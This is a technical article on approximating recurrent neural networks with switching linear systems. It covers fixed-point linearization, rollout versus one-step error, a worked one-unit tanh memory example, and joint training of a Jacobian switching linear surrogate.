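# Switching linear approximations of recurrent neural networks

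## Recurrent networks as dynamical systems, and linearizing them at fixed points

A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence one item at a time and carries an internal state from each item to the next. Engineers use RNNs for speech recognition and text classification, and neuroscientists use them to model brain recordings. Training specifies what the network should output but not how to compute it, so even the people who trained a network usually do not know what method it uses. A switching linear approximation is one way to recover that method. It replaces the nonlinear network with several linear systems and a rule that selects one of them at each time step. This helps because mathematicians can solve linear systems completely, whereas a nonlinear system may behave quite differently from one region of its state space to the next.

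### States, trajectories and fixed points

The state of the network at step $t$ is a vector $h_t$ with one number for each unit. At every step the network computes

$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, u_t),$$

where $u_t$ is the current input and $F$ is the update function, whose parameters come from training. In the simplest ("vanilla") network, $F$ multiplies the state and the input by weight matrices, adds a constant, and passes each entry through a squashing function such as tanh. Gated designs, such as the long short-term memory network (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), have a more elaborate $F$ of the same general form. A readout, usually linear, turns the state into an output.

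The state of a network with 100 units is a point in a 100-dimensional state space. As inputs arrive, the state moves through this space along a trajectory. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026), in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, trained small networks to sort requests to a voice assistant into seven intents and plotted each sentence as a trajectory. The state started at the origin and moved outward word by word, and sentences with the same intent ended in the same region.

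To find structure in this motion, analysts hold the input at a constant value $u^*$, often zero, and look for fixed points, which are states that the update leaves unchanged: $h^* = F(h^*, u^*)$. A fixed point is stable if nearby states move towards it, and its basin of attraction is the set of states that end up there. A saddle is a fixed point that nearby states approach along most directions and move away from along one or a few others. A slow point is a state that the update barely changes. All of these depend on the chosen input. Sussillo and Barak, in *Opening the Black Box* (2013), trained a 200-unit network to produce sine waves at 51 frequencies, with a constant input selecting the frequency. Each input produced its own fixed point, which did not exist under the other inputs.

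### What the eigenvalues mean

Close to a fixed point, a first-order Taylor expansion turns the update into a linear system:

$$h_t - h^* \approx J_{\text{rec}}\,(h_{t-1} - h^*) + J_{\text{inp}}\,(u_t - u^*).$$

The recurrent Jacobian $J_{\text{rec}}$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of $F$ with respect to the state. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the change in unit $i$'s next value per small change in unit $j$'s current value. The input Jacobian $J_{\text{inp}}$ contains the partial derivatives of $F$ with respect to the input. Both matrices are evaluated at a particular fixed point $h^*$ and differ from one fixed point to another.

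With the input held at $u^*$, each step multiplies the displacement from the fixed point by $J_{\text{rec}}$, so a displacement along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ is $\lambda^k$ times its original size after $k$ steps. It decays to zero if $\lambda$ lies inside the unit circle in the complex plane ($|\lambda| < 1$), grows if $\lambda$ lies outside, and does neither if $\lambda$ lies on the circle. Complex eigenvalues come in conjugate pairs and also rotate the displacement. A fixed point is stable when all its eigenvalues lie inside the circle, and a saddle when some lie inside and others outside.

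The magnitude of an eigenvalue determines a memory span, the time constant $\tau = |1/\ln|\lambda||$, measured in steps. An eigenvalue of 0.5 gives 1.4 steps, 0.99 gives about 100, and 0.999 gives about 1,000. A network that has to hold information for a long time therefore needs at least one eigenvalue very close to 1. A fixed point whose leading eigenvalue is very close to 1 is marginally stable.

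Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, showed how much one can read from these numbers. They trained an LSTM to judge whether Yelp reviews were positive or negative and found about 500 approximate fixed points, strung out along a curve. At each point the slowest direction had a time constant of roughly 1,000 words and the next two roughly 100. The average review had about 175 words, so only a handful of directions could carry anything from the first word to the last. The slowest direction ran along the curve itself, which makes the curve an approximate line attractor: a line of marginally stable points on which the state can rest anywhere. The linear system also gives the contribution of a single word $u$ that arrives $k$ steps before the end of the review,

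$$\sum_a \lambda_a^k \; r_a \, \ell_a^{\top} J_{\text{inp}}\, u,$$

in which the left eigenvector $\ell_a$ fixes how much of the word enters direction $a$ and the right eigenvector $r_a$ is the direction in which the state then moves. Positive words pushed the state one way along the line, negative words pushed it the other way, and neutral words hardly moved it. Maheswaranathan and colleagues concluded that the network mostly counts positive and negative words. They suspected that some further mechanism handles phrases such as "not bad", because on Yelp the gated networks beat a pure word-counting classifier by a few percentage points.

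### Finding the points

Sussillo and Barak's contribution was a way to find the points in the first place. Running a network until it settles finds attractors, and running it backwards finds points that repel in every direction, but neither method finds saddles. They turned the search into a minimization instead. Their networks ran in continuous time; for the discrete update used here, the quantity to minimize is

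$$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert h - F(h, u^*) \rVert^2,$$

half the squared distance that the state would travel in one step. It equals zero exactly at fixed points, whatever their stability.

The procedure starts by running the trained network on its task and recording the states it visits. A random subset of those states serves as starting points, so that the search stays in the part of state space that the network uses. From each one, a standard optimizer adjusts $h$, with the network's weights held fixed, until $q$ stops falling. The procedure keeps the end points where $q$ is below a threshold. A point counts as fixed if $q$ is as small as numerical precision allows, and as slow if $q$ has settled at a small value above that. The last step is to compute the Jacobian at each point, find its eigenvalues and eigenvectors, and project the points and some trajectories onto a few principal components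 to see how they lie relative to each other.

Sussillo and Barak ran 600 searches for fixed points in a 1,000-unit network that stored three independent binary values, each set by brief input pulses. They found 26 distinct fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of the three values. Two had four unstable directions and no obvious use. The rest were saddles with a single unstable direction, lying between the attractors. To test whether the network used these saddles, Sussillo and Barak chose one transition between attractors and gradually raised the strength of the input pulse from 0 to 1. As the pulse grew stronger, the trajectory passed closer to a saddle and then crossed over to the other attractor.

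Analysts choose the threshold on $q$, and their choices vary. Maheswaranathan and colleagues accepted points below $10^{-8}$, as did Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues, who started their search from more than 25,000 visited states. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) used a threshold of $10^{-10}$ and only six starting points for each of two rhythms. The thresholds are not directly comparable, because some definitions of $q$ divide by the number of units and others drop the factor of one half.

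The state still drifts at a slow point, so linearizing there needs some justification. Sussillo and Barak considered displacements from the point for which the linear term of the Taylor expansion is larger than both the constant term, which is the drift, and the quadratic term. At a true fixed point the drift is zero, so some neighbourhood always qualifies. Around a slow point, the displacements that qualify form a ring, far enough out for the linear term to exceed the drift and close enough for it to exceed the quadratic term. In the sine-wave network, the linear term was at least twice the quadratic one on all 51 trajectories, even though the oscillations ran at a distance from the fixed points, and the eigenvalues closely predicted the target frequencies.

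### What the theory covers

The Hartman–Grobman theorem supports this practice for hyperbolic fixed points, where the linearization has no eigenvalue of magnitude 1. In a neighbourhood of such a point, a continuous change of coordinates maps the trajectories of the nonlinear system onto those of its linearization, so the linearization preserves the type of fixed point, such as an attractor or a saddle.

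The theorem gives no size for the neighbourhood and no bound on the numerical error inside it, and it does not apply to distant states. It also excludes the marginal case. For example, the single-unit updates $h - h^3$ and $h + h^3$ both have a fixed point at zero with derivative 1, so their linearizations are identical and predict that a small displacement will stay the same. In fact the first update slowly shrinks the displacement and the second makes it grow. This exclusion matters because a network that stores information over many steps needs eigenvalues near 1. An eigenvalue of 0.999 is still hyperbolic, but the neighbourhood where the theorem holds may be very small. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, acknowledged the problem and judged that it had not done much harm in practice.

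The method is still used on much larger systems. Hannagan (2026), in *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve*, applied it to the Continuous Thought Machine, an image classifier that updates a state of 4,096 units for 50 internal steps while it attends to different parts of a picture. The network also has a memory that changes at every step, so Hannagan froze the memory and studied the remaining update. Iterating the frozen update converged in 3,055 of 3,072 cases, and 3,456 restarts from other states all converged to the same points. At every fixed point the largest eigenvalue magnitude was below 1 (median 0.15, maximum 0.95), so the theorem's conditions hold there. But iteration can only reach attractors, so this search could not have found saddles.

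Hannagan's results also show why eigenvalues alone can mislead. The largest factor by which a single step could stretch a displacement had a median of 3.2 and reached 74, even though every displacement eventually dies away. A matrix can do this when its eigenvectors are far from perpendicular (a non-normal matrix). Its eigenvalues describe long-run behavior, which can differ greatly from the first few steps. The fixed point also moved at every step as the memory changed, and the state followed one step behind, about seven times closer to the previous fixed point than to the current one.

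### Three complaints

Smith and colleagues listed three drawbacks of fixed-point linearization. These drawbacks are the main reason to build a surrogate, a simpler model analyzed in place of the network.

Linearization requires a separate numerical optimization after training. The function $q$ has many local minima, so the analyst has to choose starting points, tolerances and a threshold, and cannot be certain of finding every point that matters.

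The search returns a collection of points but no rule for choosing which one applies to a given state. The usual convention is to take the nearest one in Euclidean distance, but that choice doesn't follow from the network's equations. Sussillo and Barak faced a small version of this problem in the sine-wave network, where the four slowest oscillations had two fixed points each. They picked the point in the middle of the oscillation because it matched how the other 47 worked. That was a sensible judgement, but a surrogate that runs by itself would need a rule for making the choice.

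Errors accumulate when the linear pieces run forward. There are two ways to measure how far a linear approximation strays. The one-step error restarts the approximation from the network's true state at every step and asks how well it predicts the next one. The rollout error starts the approximation once and lets it run on its own output to the end of the sequence. Either way, the usual measure is the relative error

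$$\frac{\lVert h_t^{\text{RNN}} - h_t^{\text{lin}} \rVert}{\lVert h_t^{\text{RNN}} \rVert},$$

where $h_t^{\text{RNN}}$ is the network's state and $h_t^{\text{lin}}$ the approximation's. In the sentiment LSTM, Maheswaranathan and colleagues found a one-step error of around 10% when they linearized at the nearest fixed point. Over many steps the trajectories diverged, and the linearized network classified reviews much worse than the original. A linear model that they trained directly on the task was only about 3% worse than the LSTM. Linear dynamics were therefore nearly good enough for the task, and the damage came from errors in the approximation.

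Errors build up most in memory networks. Suppose each step adds an error $\varepsilon$ along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$, while the errors already present shrink by the factor $\lambda$. For $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the total approaches $\varepsilon/(1-\lambda)$, so with $\lambda = 0.5$ it never exceeds $2\varepsilon$. Along the direction that stores the evidence, $\lambda = 1$ and earlier errors do not shrink, so after a 175-word review the total is $175\varepsilon$ unless errors of opposite sign cancel.

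The relative error can also mislead because it divides by the length of the state vector, so a network whose states all lie far from the origin will have small percentage errors whatever its dynamics. When the state moves slowly, even a surrogate that predicts no change will have a small one-step error. An error of 10% is good if the state typically moves by half its length in a step, but poor if it moves by a twentieth, because predicting no change would then give an error of about 5%.

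### Switching linear dynamical systems

Several linear systems plus a selection rule make up a model with an established name and form. A switching linear dynamical system (SLDS) has a discrete variable $z_t$, which takes one of $K$ values and picks the linear system, or regime, active at step $t$:

$$h_t = A^{(z_t)} h_{t-1} + V^{(z_t)} u_t + b^{(z_t)} + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \varepsilon_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, Q^{(z_t)}).$$

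Each regime has its own matrix $A$ for the recurrent dynamics, input matrix $V$, constant offset $b$, and covariance $Q$ for the random noise $\varepsilon_t$. In the basic version, $z_t$ follows a Markov chain, so the probability of the next regime depends only on the current one. Later versions let this probability depend on the continuous state as well. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inference of Switching Linear Dynamical Systems* (Fox, Sudderth and colleagues, 2010) describes the model as a hidden Markov model in which each hidden state has its own linear dynamical system.

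The model comes from tracking and control engineering, where papers from 1970 and 1978 studied how to estimate a system's state when its parameters switch, as a missile's do when it starts an evasive manoeuvre. A related approach in control theory, piecewise-linear regulation, applies a different linear control law in each region of the state space.

Fixed-point linearization fits this form exactly, without the noise. Each fixed or slow point $h^*$ supplies one regime, with $A = J_{\text{rec}}$, $V = J_{\text{inp}}$ and $b = F(h^*, u^*) - J_{\text{rec}} h^* - J_{\text{inp}} u^*$, and the switching rule selects the nearest point. Sussillo and Barak built such a system from a 100-unit network that reported the average of the last two input pulses. The network stored the two pulse values on a two-dimensional sheet of slow points. After each pulse ended, they replaced the network with the linear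 system of the closest of 2,000 slow points, reselected at every time step, and ran it for 20 simulated seconds. They then decoded the two stored values from both the linear system and the full network. The mean squared difference was 0.0067 for the newest pulse and 0.074 for the one before it. Pulses ranged from −1 to 1, so the second figure means a typical discrepancy of about 0.27. The original network's squared error on its task was far smaller, on the order of $10^{-7}$. The test was also mild, since the full network processed each pulse and the linear systems ran only after it ended.

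### Three questions to ask of a surrogate

Rollout error is a stricter test than one-step error of whether the surrogate follows the network. The two are easy to mix up when comparing surrogates. For instance, Smith and colleagues proposed a surrogate that trains together with the network and uses a small second network to choose where to linearize. They scored it on full rollouts, but scored standard linearization one step at a time because its rollouts diverged.

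A surrogate can solve the same task as the original network without working the same way. The directly trained linear sentiment model, for example, came within about 3% of the LSTM's accuracy without being derived from the LSTM. A faithful surrogate has to reproduce the network's own trajectories, fixed points and responses to input. *JEDI* (2026), which presents a method for inferring dynamics from recorded activity, includes a check of this sort, comparing the fixed points of a network trained on a memory task with those of the model inferred from that network's activity. The comparison is made by eye, in a few principal components.

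Two systems must have matching fixed points to be the same, but how much a match proves depends on how distinctive the fixed points are. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a survey, reports that networks trained on the same task end up with widely different weights but the same fixed-point topology. If that were always true, a match would show little more than that two systems solve the same task. The intent-detection networks don't fully fit this pattern. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues found five attractors and 16 saddles in a 10-unit vanilla network, and three attractors and four saddles in a 16-unit GRU, both trained on the same seven intents. Some of that difference may come from the search for fixed points, but it suggests that fixed points carry information about the particular network, at least on tasks more complex than storing a bit or adding up evidence.

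Linearity makes each piece of a surrogate easier to understand, but it doesn't reduce the number of pieces. The 2,000 slow points of the averaging network have 2,000 Jacobians of 10,000 entries each, so the surrogate uses 20 million numbers to describe a network with 10,000 recurrent weights. It was still readable because the points lay on a sheet and all had the same two slow directions, one for each number the network had to store. Adding regimes generally lets a surrogate approximate the network more closely, but it also leaves the reader with more to explain unless the regimes are arranged in some such simple way.

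## A one-unit memory network replaced by linear pieces, worked by hand

A network with a single unit can already store something, and it is small enough that a reader can check every step of a linear approximation on a calculator. Take the update

$$x' = \tanh(2x + u),$$

where $x$ is the current state, $u$ the input and $x'$ the next state. Knorozova and Ronca (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades*, proved that a tanh unit with any recurrent weight above 1 can work as a flip-flop, a device that holds one bit until a strong enough input changes it. The weight here is 2.

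### Three fixed points

With no input, a fixed point satisfies $x = \tanh(2x)$. Zero is one solution. The curve $x' = \tanh(2x)$ has slope 2 at the origin, steeper than the line $x' = x$, and then flattens, so it crosses the line once more on each side, at $x = \pm 0.9575$. With a weight between 0 and 1, the curve would meet the line only at zero. *On the Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades with Identity* (2024) shows that the unit would then have only one fixed point and could not store a memory.

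Both Jacobians are single numbers in this network. The slope with respect to the state is $2(1 - \tanh^2(2x+u))$, and the slope with respect to the input is half of that. At a fixed point without input, $\tanh(2x)$ equals $x$, so the state slope is $2(1 - x^2)$, which is 2 at zero and 0.166 at $\pm 0.9575$. Zero is therefore unstable and the outer points are stable. Positive states end up at the upper point and negative ones at the lower, so the sign of the state is the stored bit.

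The unit keeps this bit forever, although neither stable point has a slope near 1. Storing one bit takes two basins of attraction, and within each basin the state can return to the stable point at any speed. Only a graded quantity, such as a running count of positive words, needs a direction along which displacements persist.

### The surrogate and its path

Fixed-point linearization supplies one linear regime for each of the three points. The nearest-point rule puts the boundaries halfway between neighboring points, at $\pm 0.479$:

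$$G(x) = \begin{cases} -0.9575 + 0.166\,(x + 0.9575) & x < -0.479 \\ 2x & -0.479 \le x \le 0.479 \\ 0.9575 + 0.166\,(x - 0.9575) & x > 0.479 \end{cases}$$

The table follows the network and the surrogate from a starting state of 0.1, with both errors given as absolute differences.

| Step | Network | Surrogate | Rollout error | One-step error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.200 | 0.0026 | 0.0026 |
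| 2 | 0.375 | 0.400 | 0.0246 | 0.0193 |
| 3 | 0.636 | 0.800 | 0.1643 | 0.1152 |
| 4 | 0.854 | 0.931 | 0.0771 | 0.0498 |
| 5 | 0.936 | 0.953 | 0.0167 | 0.0039 |
| 6 | 0.954 | 0.957 | 0.0029 | 0.0001 |

Both runs arrive at 0.9575, but the surrogate's trajectory is inaccurate. At the third step its state differs from the network's by 26%, and from then on it runs about one step ahead. The surrogate doubles the state until it crosses the boundary. The network's growth factor falls as tanh flattens, from 1.97 to 1.90, 1.69 and 1.34 over the first four steps.

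### Where the errors come from

Each regime is a tangent line to the curve, accurate only near the point where it touches. Taylor's theorem bounds the error at a point by half the largest second derivative between it and the expansion point, times the squared distance between them. Near the upper memory, this is about 0.32 times the squared distance. At 0.936, a distance of 0.021, the formula gives 0.0001, which matches the table. At 0.854, five times as far away, it gives 0.0034, and the true error is 0.0039. At 0.636, it gives 0.033, but the true error is 0.050 because the higher-order terms are no longer negligible.

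The second derivative of tanh is zero only at zero, so the error there starts with a cubic term, about $\tfrac{8}{3}x^3$. The middle regime is therefore accurate close to zero, with an error of 0.0026 at 0.1, but the error grows quickly, to 0.115 at 0.375.

The rollout error also depends on what happens to old mistakes. Write $F$ for the network's update without input, $\hat{x}_t$ for the surrogate's state and $E_t = |\hat{x}_t - x_t|$ for the gap. Adding and subtracting $F(\hat{x}_t)$ splits the next gap in two:

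$$E_{t+1} \le |G(\hat{x}_t) - F(\hat{x}_t)| + |F(\hat{x}_t) - F(x_t)| \le d + L\,E_t.$$

$d$ is the largest one-step error at any state the runs visit. $L$ is the network's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which one update can stretch the distance between two states. In this network, $L$ is the steepest slope, 2.

The same inequality is a standard result in model-based reinforcement learning, where an agent plans by running a learned model of its environment forward. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls the effect the compounding error phenomenon and traces observations of it back to work by Lorenz in 1972. If there is no initial error, the gap after $k$ steps is at most $d(1 + L + \dots + L^{k-1})$, as *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) proves. An initial gap $E_0$ adds $L^k E_0$ to this bound, as in the closed form in *SJEPA*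 (2026). At $L = 1$ the bound grows linearly with the number of steps, as in the sentiment LSTM, and above 1 it grows exponentially. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) attributes this growth to the recursion, since each step applies the map to a state that is already wrong.

For the one-unit network, the worst one-step error is 0.214, which occurs just inside the boundary at 0.479. The bound allows gaps of 0.21, 0.64 and 1.50 after one, two and three steps. After four steps it allows 3.2, which is uninformative because states between −1 and 1 can differ by at most 2. The true gap never exceeded 0.164. The bound is loose because it assumes the steepest slope and the worst error at every step, whereas the actual run leaves the steep region after three steps.

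The gap between the two runs can be tracked exactly from step to step, because the surrogate is a straight line within each regime and both runs happen to change regime together. At the third step, the unstable regime doubles the old gap of 0.0246, and a new error of 0.1152 brings the total to 0.164. At the fourth, both states are in the stable upper regime, which shrinks the old gap to a sixth of its size, or 0.027, and the new error adds 0.050.

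Amplification near zero can also change which memory a state reaches. States that start at 0.001 and −0.001 are at 0.726 and −0.726 after ten steps, and they end in opposite memories. The surrogate sorts such states correctly only because its middle fixed point is exactly where the network's is. If a numerical search had placed that point at 0.002, the surrogate would send a state of 0.001 to the lower memory, while the network would send it to the upper one. The point is easy to place in a symmetric one-unit network, but in a trained network its accuracy depends on the tolerance of the search.

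### The jump at the boundary

The lines on either side of 0.479 do not meet there. The middle regime maps a state just below the boundary to 0.9575, and the upper regime maps a state just above it to 0.878. The network maps both to about 0.743. The surrogate therefore reverses the order of neighboring states across the boundary, sending 0.478 to 0.956 but 0.480 to 0.878. The network cannot do this because its update always increases with the state.

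*Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) derives the same error bound with the Lipschitz constant of the learned model in place of the true one. A surrogate that jumps has no finite Lipschitz constant, because two states on either side of the boundary can be arbitrarily close and still land 0.08 apart. So for nearest-point surrogates, only the bound with the network's own constant is useful.

The switching rule causes the jumps, since the same three lines can form a continuous map. The middle and upper lines cross at 0.435, and moving the boundaries to $\pm 0.435$ removes the jumps and cuts the worst one-step error from 0.214 to 0.169. The move doesn't increase the error at any state. For positive states the curve bends downward, so every tangent lies above it and the lower of two tangents is always more accurate. Euclidean distance to a fixed point ignores this curvature, and even in one dimension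 it selects the worse line for states between 0.435 and 0.479. The run from 0.1 is the same with either set of boundaries, because none of its states falls in that interval.

### Fewer pieces, or continuous ones

Dropping the middle regime leaves two linear systems with a boundary at zero. This surrogate keeps both memories in the right places, with the right slopes and basins, but it loses the slow departure from zero. From 0.1 it goes to 0.815 in one step, while the network takes four steps to pass 0.8. From 0.001 it goes to 0.798 in one step, while the network takes eleven steps to get that far.

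The number of steps the network takes to settle depends on where it starts. Near zero, halving the starting distance from zero adds about one step. The two-regime surrogate loses this dependence, so it would work for predicting the final bit but would mislead anyone studying how long a decision takes or how a weak disturbance brings the network close to the point between its memories. The surrogate also needs the jump at zero, from −0.798 to 0.798, because a continuous map of one variable must have at least three linear pieces to have two stable fixed points.

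The simplest continuous version is

$$x' = \mathrm{clip}(2x, -1, 1),$$

which doubles the state and cuts the result off at −1 and 1. Its pieces meet at $\pm 0.5$. From 0.1 it gives 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1 and 1. It preserves the order of states and it reproduces the departure from zero as well as the middle tangent does, since the two coincide there. Its memories, however, sit at $\pm 1$, so a permanent error of 0.0425 remains after the run has settled. The slope at those memories is 0, so a small displacement disappears in a single step instead of shrinking to a sixth. Its worst one-step error, 0.238 at a state of 0.5, is slightly larger than that of the nearest-point surrogate. Continuity makes the map better behaved and easier to analyze without making it closer to the network.

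### A pulse that flips the bit

All of these comparisons ran without input, yet a memory is useful only if something can change it. Suppose the network rests at the upper memory and receives $u = -2$ for one step. It moves to

$$\tanh(2 \times 0.9575 - 2) = \tanh(-0.085) = -0.085.$$

The state is now slightly negative. With the input back at zero, it moves through −0.168, −0.324, −0.570, −0.814 and −0.926, so the bit has flipped.

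The surrogate's upper regime has an input slope of only 0.083, so its next state is $0.9575 - 0.083 \times 2 = 0.791$. The state then rises to 0.930 and returns to where it began. The surrogate therefore misses the input-driven switch between memories that the network is meant to perform, even though it follows the undisturbed network to the correct memory from every starting state.

| Pulse | Network after the pulse | Upper regime after the pulse | Network's final memory |
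|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.724 | 0.874 | upper |
| −1.9 | 0.015 | 0.799 | upper |
| −2 | −0.085 | 0.791 | lower |
| −3 | −0.795 | 0.708 | lower |

The network flips for any pulse below −1.915, which is twice the memory's value with the sign reversed. A pulse of −1.9 leaves the state at 0.015, just above zero, and it then takes seven steps to climb back above 0.8. Sussillo and Barak saw their three-bit network approach an unstable point in the same way when they raised the pulse strength. In the surrogate, a single pulse would have to be below −11.5 to turn the state negative. The two thresholds differ by a factor of 6.0, which is one divided by the state slope at the memory. The failure is therefore systematic for a unit of this kind. The more firmly the unit holds its bit, the flatter the curve is at the memory, and the more the linearization underestimates the effect of an input that could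 change the bit.

The surrogate's middle regime, which has an input slope of 1, would give $2 \times 0.9575 - 2 = -0.085$, correct to three decimals. The rule never selects it, because the rule depends only on the state, which is at the upper memory. The network's slope depends on the whole argument $2x + u$, which the pulse has moved from the flat part of tanh to the steep part. A clipped map with the input inside, $\mathrm{clip}(2x + u, -1, 1)$, switches according to that argument and flips for any pulse below −2, close to the true threshold. At exactly −2, the state lands on zero and stays there.

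Another possible remedy is to linearize around the pulse's own fixed point, but this fails in the opposite direction, by predicting a flip that doesn't happen. Under $u = -2$ the network has a single fixed point, at −0.9993, and the tangent there maps the upper memory to −0.994. This gives the correct memory, though the value is far from the true −0.085. Under $u = -1$ the single fixed point is at −0.995, and the tangent maps the upper memory to −0.956, which is a flip. The actual network moves only to 0.724 and then recovers.

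Published tests of linearized memory networks have mostly avoided the problem. Sussillo and Barak replaced the averaging network with linear systems only after each pulse, and Smith and colleagues recoded the inputs of their memory task so that the model could respond to them linearly.

### Weak inputs that last

A weaker input can also erase the bit if it lasts. *On the Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades with Identity* shows that a tanh unit with a weight above 1 has one, two or three fixed points, depending on the input. With a weight of 2, the upper memory exists only for constant inputs above −0.533. Knorozova and Ronca's conditions guarantee that inputs within ±0.533 never erase the bit, however long they continue. Their conditions also imply that an input of −2.88 or below resets the unit in one step from any state. For inputs between −2.88 and −0.533, the outcome depends on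 the unit's state and on how long the input lasts.

When the input is held at −0.6, for example, the upper memory no longer exists, but the state moves away from it slowly: 0.866, 0.811, 0.771, 0.736, 0.703, turning negative only at the twelfth step. Around 0.74 it moves by 0.034 per step. Sussillo and Barak call such a place a ghost, a slow point that remains after a fixed point has vanished. The nearest-point surrogate, built from the fixed points at zero input, settles at 0.898 under the same input and returns to 0.9575 when the input ends. Only a constant input stronger than −4.8, nine times the true limit, would drive it out of the upper regime.

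## How a network is trained together with its linear approximation

The one-unit network is hard to approximate with lines because its curve bends so sharply between its fixed points. Anyone who linearizes a network after training has to work with whatever curve training produced. Smith and colleagues instead train the network and a switching linear approximation of it at the same time, using the approximation's errors to update the weights of both. They call this joint training co-training and the method the Jacobian switching linear dynamical system (JSLDS).

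### One step of the surrogate

The JSLDS has its own state $a_t$, with as many entries as the network's state $h_t$. At each step a small second network, the expansion network $E$, maps the surrogate's previous state to an expansion point, the state around which the surrogate linearizes:

$$e_t^* = E(a_{t-1};\phi).$$

The surrogate then updates its state linearly:

$$a_t - e_t^* = \frac{\partial F}{\partial h}(e_t^*, u^*;\theta)\,(a_{t-1} - e_t^*) + \frac{\partial F}{\partial u}(e_t^*, u^*;\theta)\,(u_t - u^*).$$

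Here $\theta$ stands for the weights of the main network $F$ and $\phi$ for those of the expansion network $E$. In the experiments, $E$ was a two-layer perceptron (a plain feedforward network), and each layer had as many tanh units as the state has entries.

The two matrices are the recurrent and input Jacobians of the main network, so the JSLDS stores no matrices of its own, and any change to $\theta$ changes both systems. Both systems also use the same readout. Once trained, the JSLDS runs forward from its own states without using the network's trajectory.

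This design avoids two of the problems with fixed-point linearization. The expansion network supplies the fixed points, so researchers don't have to search for them after training or decide which one applies to a given state. Whether errors still accumulate depends on the training loss.

### The constant that the update leaves out

The full first-order expansion of the network around $e_t^*$ begins with the constant $F(e_t^*, u^*)$. The JSLDS update has $e_t^*$ in that place. The difference between them is the drift at the expansion point:

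$$F(e_t^*, u^*) - e_t^*.$$

Away from fixed and slow points, the update therefore drops a significant term. If the expansion network for the one-unit memory always returned 0.9 near the upper memory, whose true position is 0.9575, the surrogate would settle at 0.9, because the update treats every expansion point as a fixed point. With the missing constant term restored, the same tangent would settle at 0.959.

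Leaving the constant out does discourage $E$ from simply copying its input, though. Suppose it did, so that $e_t^* = a_{t-1}$. With the constant included, the surrogate would compute $F(a_{t-1}, u^*)$ plus a linear response to the input. It would be exact whenever the input equals $u^*$, but it would explain nothing, because every state would have its own regime. Without the constant, the surrogate would stay where it is until an input arrives, which is a poor approximation unless the network itself hardly moves.

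Other methods keep the constant term. *Self-supervised contrastive learning performs non-linear system identification* (2024) approximates nonlinear dynamics with Taylor expansions around a set of reference points, and notes that a perfect fit becomes trivial as the number of points approaches the number of time steps. *Towards Scalable and Stable Parallelization of Nonlinear RNNs* (Gonzalez, Warrington, Smith, Linderman and colleagues, 2024) studies DEER, an algorithm that Lim and colleagues developed to compute network trajectories in parallel. DEER starts with a guess for the whole sequence of states, linearizes the network around each guessed state, solves the resulting linear recursion, and uses the solution as its next guess.

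Gonzalez and colleagues proved that, in exact arithmetic, this procedure reaches the true trajectory in at most as many rounds as there are time steps, even if arbitrary finite matrices replace the Jacobians. A linear recursion with a separate regime at every step can therefore reproduce a network's trajectory exactly even when its matrices contain no information about the network. An accurate approximation is evidence about the network's mechanism only when something limits the choice of regimes. The JSLDS limits this choice by requiring expansion points to be fixed or slow points.

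### The constant input

The user has to choose $u^*$, the input at which the method linearizes. Smith and colleagues set it to zero for a task in which the network stores three binary values. Zero is the input when no pulse arrives. They describe it as the average input, but each channel is a pair of numbers that takes the values (1, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 1) equally often, so each entry averages one third.

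The second task needed a different $u^*$. The network received two noisy streams and a static context input that determined which stream to add up. The entries of $u^*$ were zero for the streams and equal to the trial's own value for the context, because each context has its own fixed points and the context is never zero in the task. Since the context entries of $u_t$ and $u^*$ are equal, they cancel in the last term of the update, and the context affects the surrogate only through the Jacobians. The expansion network's only input is $a_{t-1}$, so it can respond to the context only after the context has changed the state.

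Brief pulses are harder to handle. A standard expansion network would return the same point whether or not a pulse had arrived, so it could not respond to the pulse of −2 that flips the one-unit memory. In their supplement, Smith and colleagues list alternatives in which $E$ also receives the current input, the previous expansion point, or both, but they leave these to future work. With the current input, $E$ could return 0 when the pulse arrives, and the update would give the correct −0.085.

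### Four terms in the loss

Training minimizes a weighted sum:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{\text{RNN}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{RNN}} + \lambda_{\text{JSLDS}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{JSLDS}} + \lambda_e R_e + \lambda_a R_a.$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RNN}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{JSLDS}}$ are the task losses of the two systems, each computed from its own run. Only $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RNN}}$ directly trains the nonlinear network to do the task. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{JSLDS}}$ is needed because the surrogate could otherwise stay close to the network and still give wrong outputs, as the linearized sentiment network did. This can happen because even a small error in the state changes the output greatly if it lies along the readout.

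The fixed-point regularizer measures the drift at the expansion points:

$$R_e = \sum_t \lVert e_t^* - F(e_t^*, u^*;\theta)\rVert^2.$$

Apart from a factor of one half, each term is the function $q$ that Sussillo and Barak minimized with the weights held fixed. Here the weights also change, so the optimizer can reduce the drift either by moving the expansion point or by changing the network to make that point a fixed point. Without $R_e$, the expansion points could be anywhere, and the surrogate's regimes would no longer be first-order approximations of the network. $R_e$ would be useless on its own, because it is zero for any network whose state never changes.

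The approximation regularizer compares the two trajectories:

$$R_a = \sum_t \lVert a_t - h_t\rVert^2.$$

$R_a$ prevents the two systems from solving the task in different ways. Because $a_t$ comes from the surrogate's own run, $R_a$ is a squared rollout error, so training penalizes accumulated errors directly. Both regularizers measure absolute distances, so training can also lower them by making the network's states small and its readout weights large. Such rescaling alone would not improve the relative error that Smith and colleagues report.

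At every training step, the optimizer updates $\theta$ and $\phi$ together by backpropagation through time, the standard way of training recurrent networks. Smith and colleagues contrast this with generative adversarial networks, in which two networks take turns learning while the other is held fixed.

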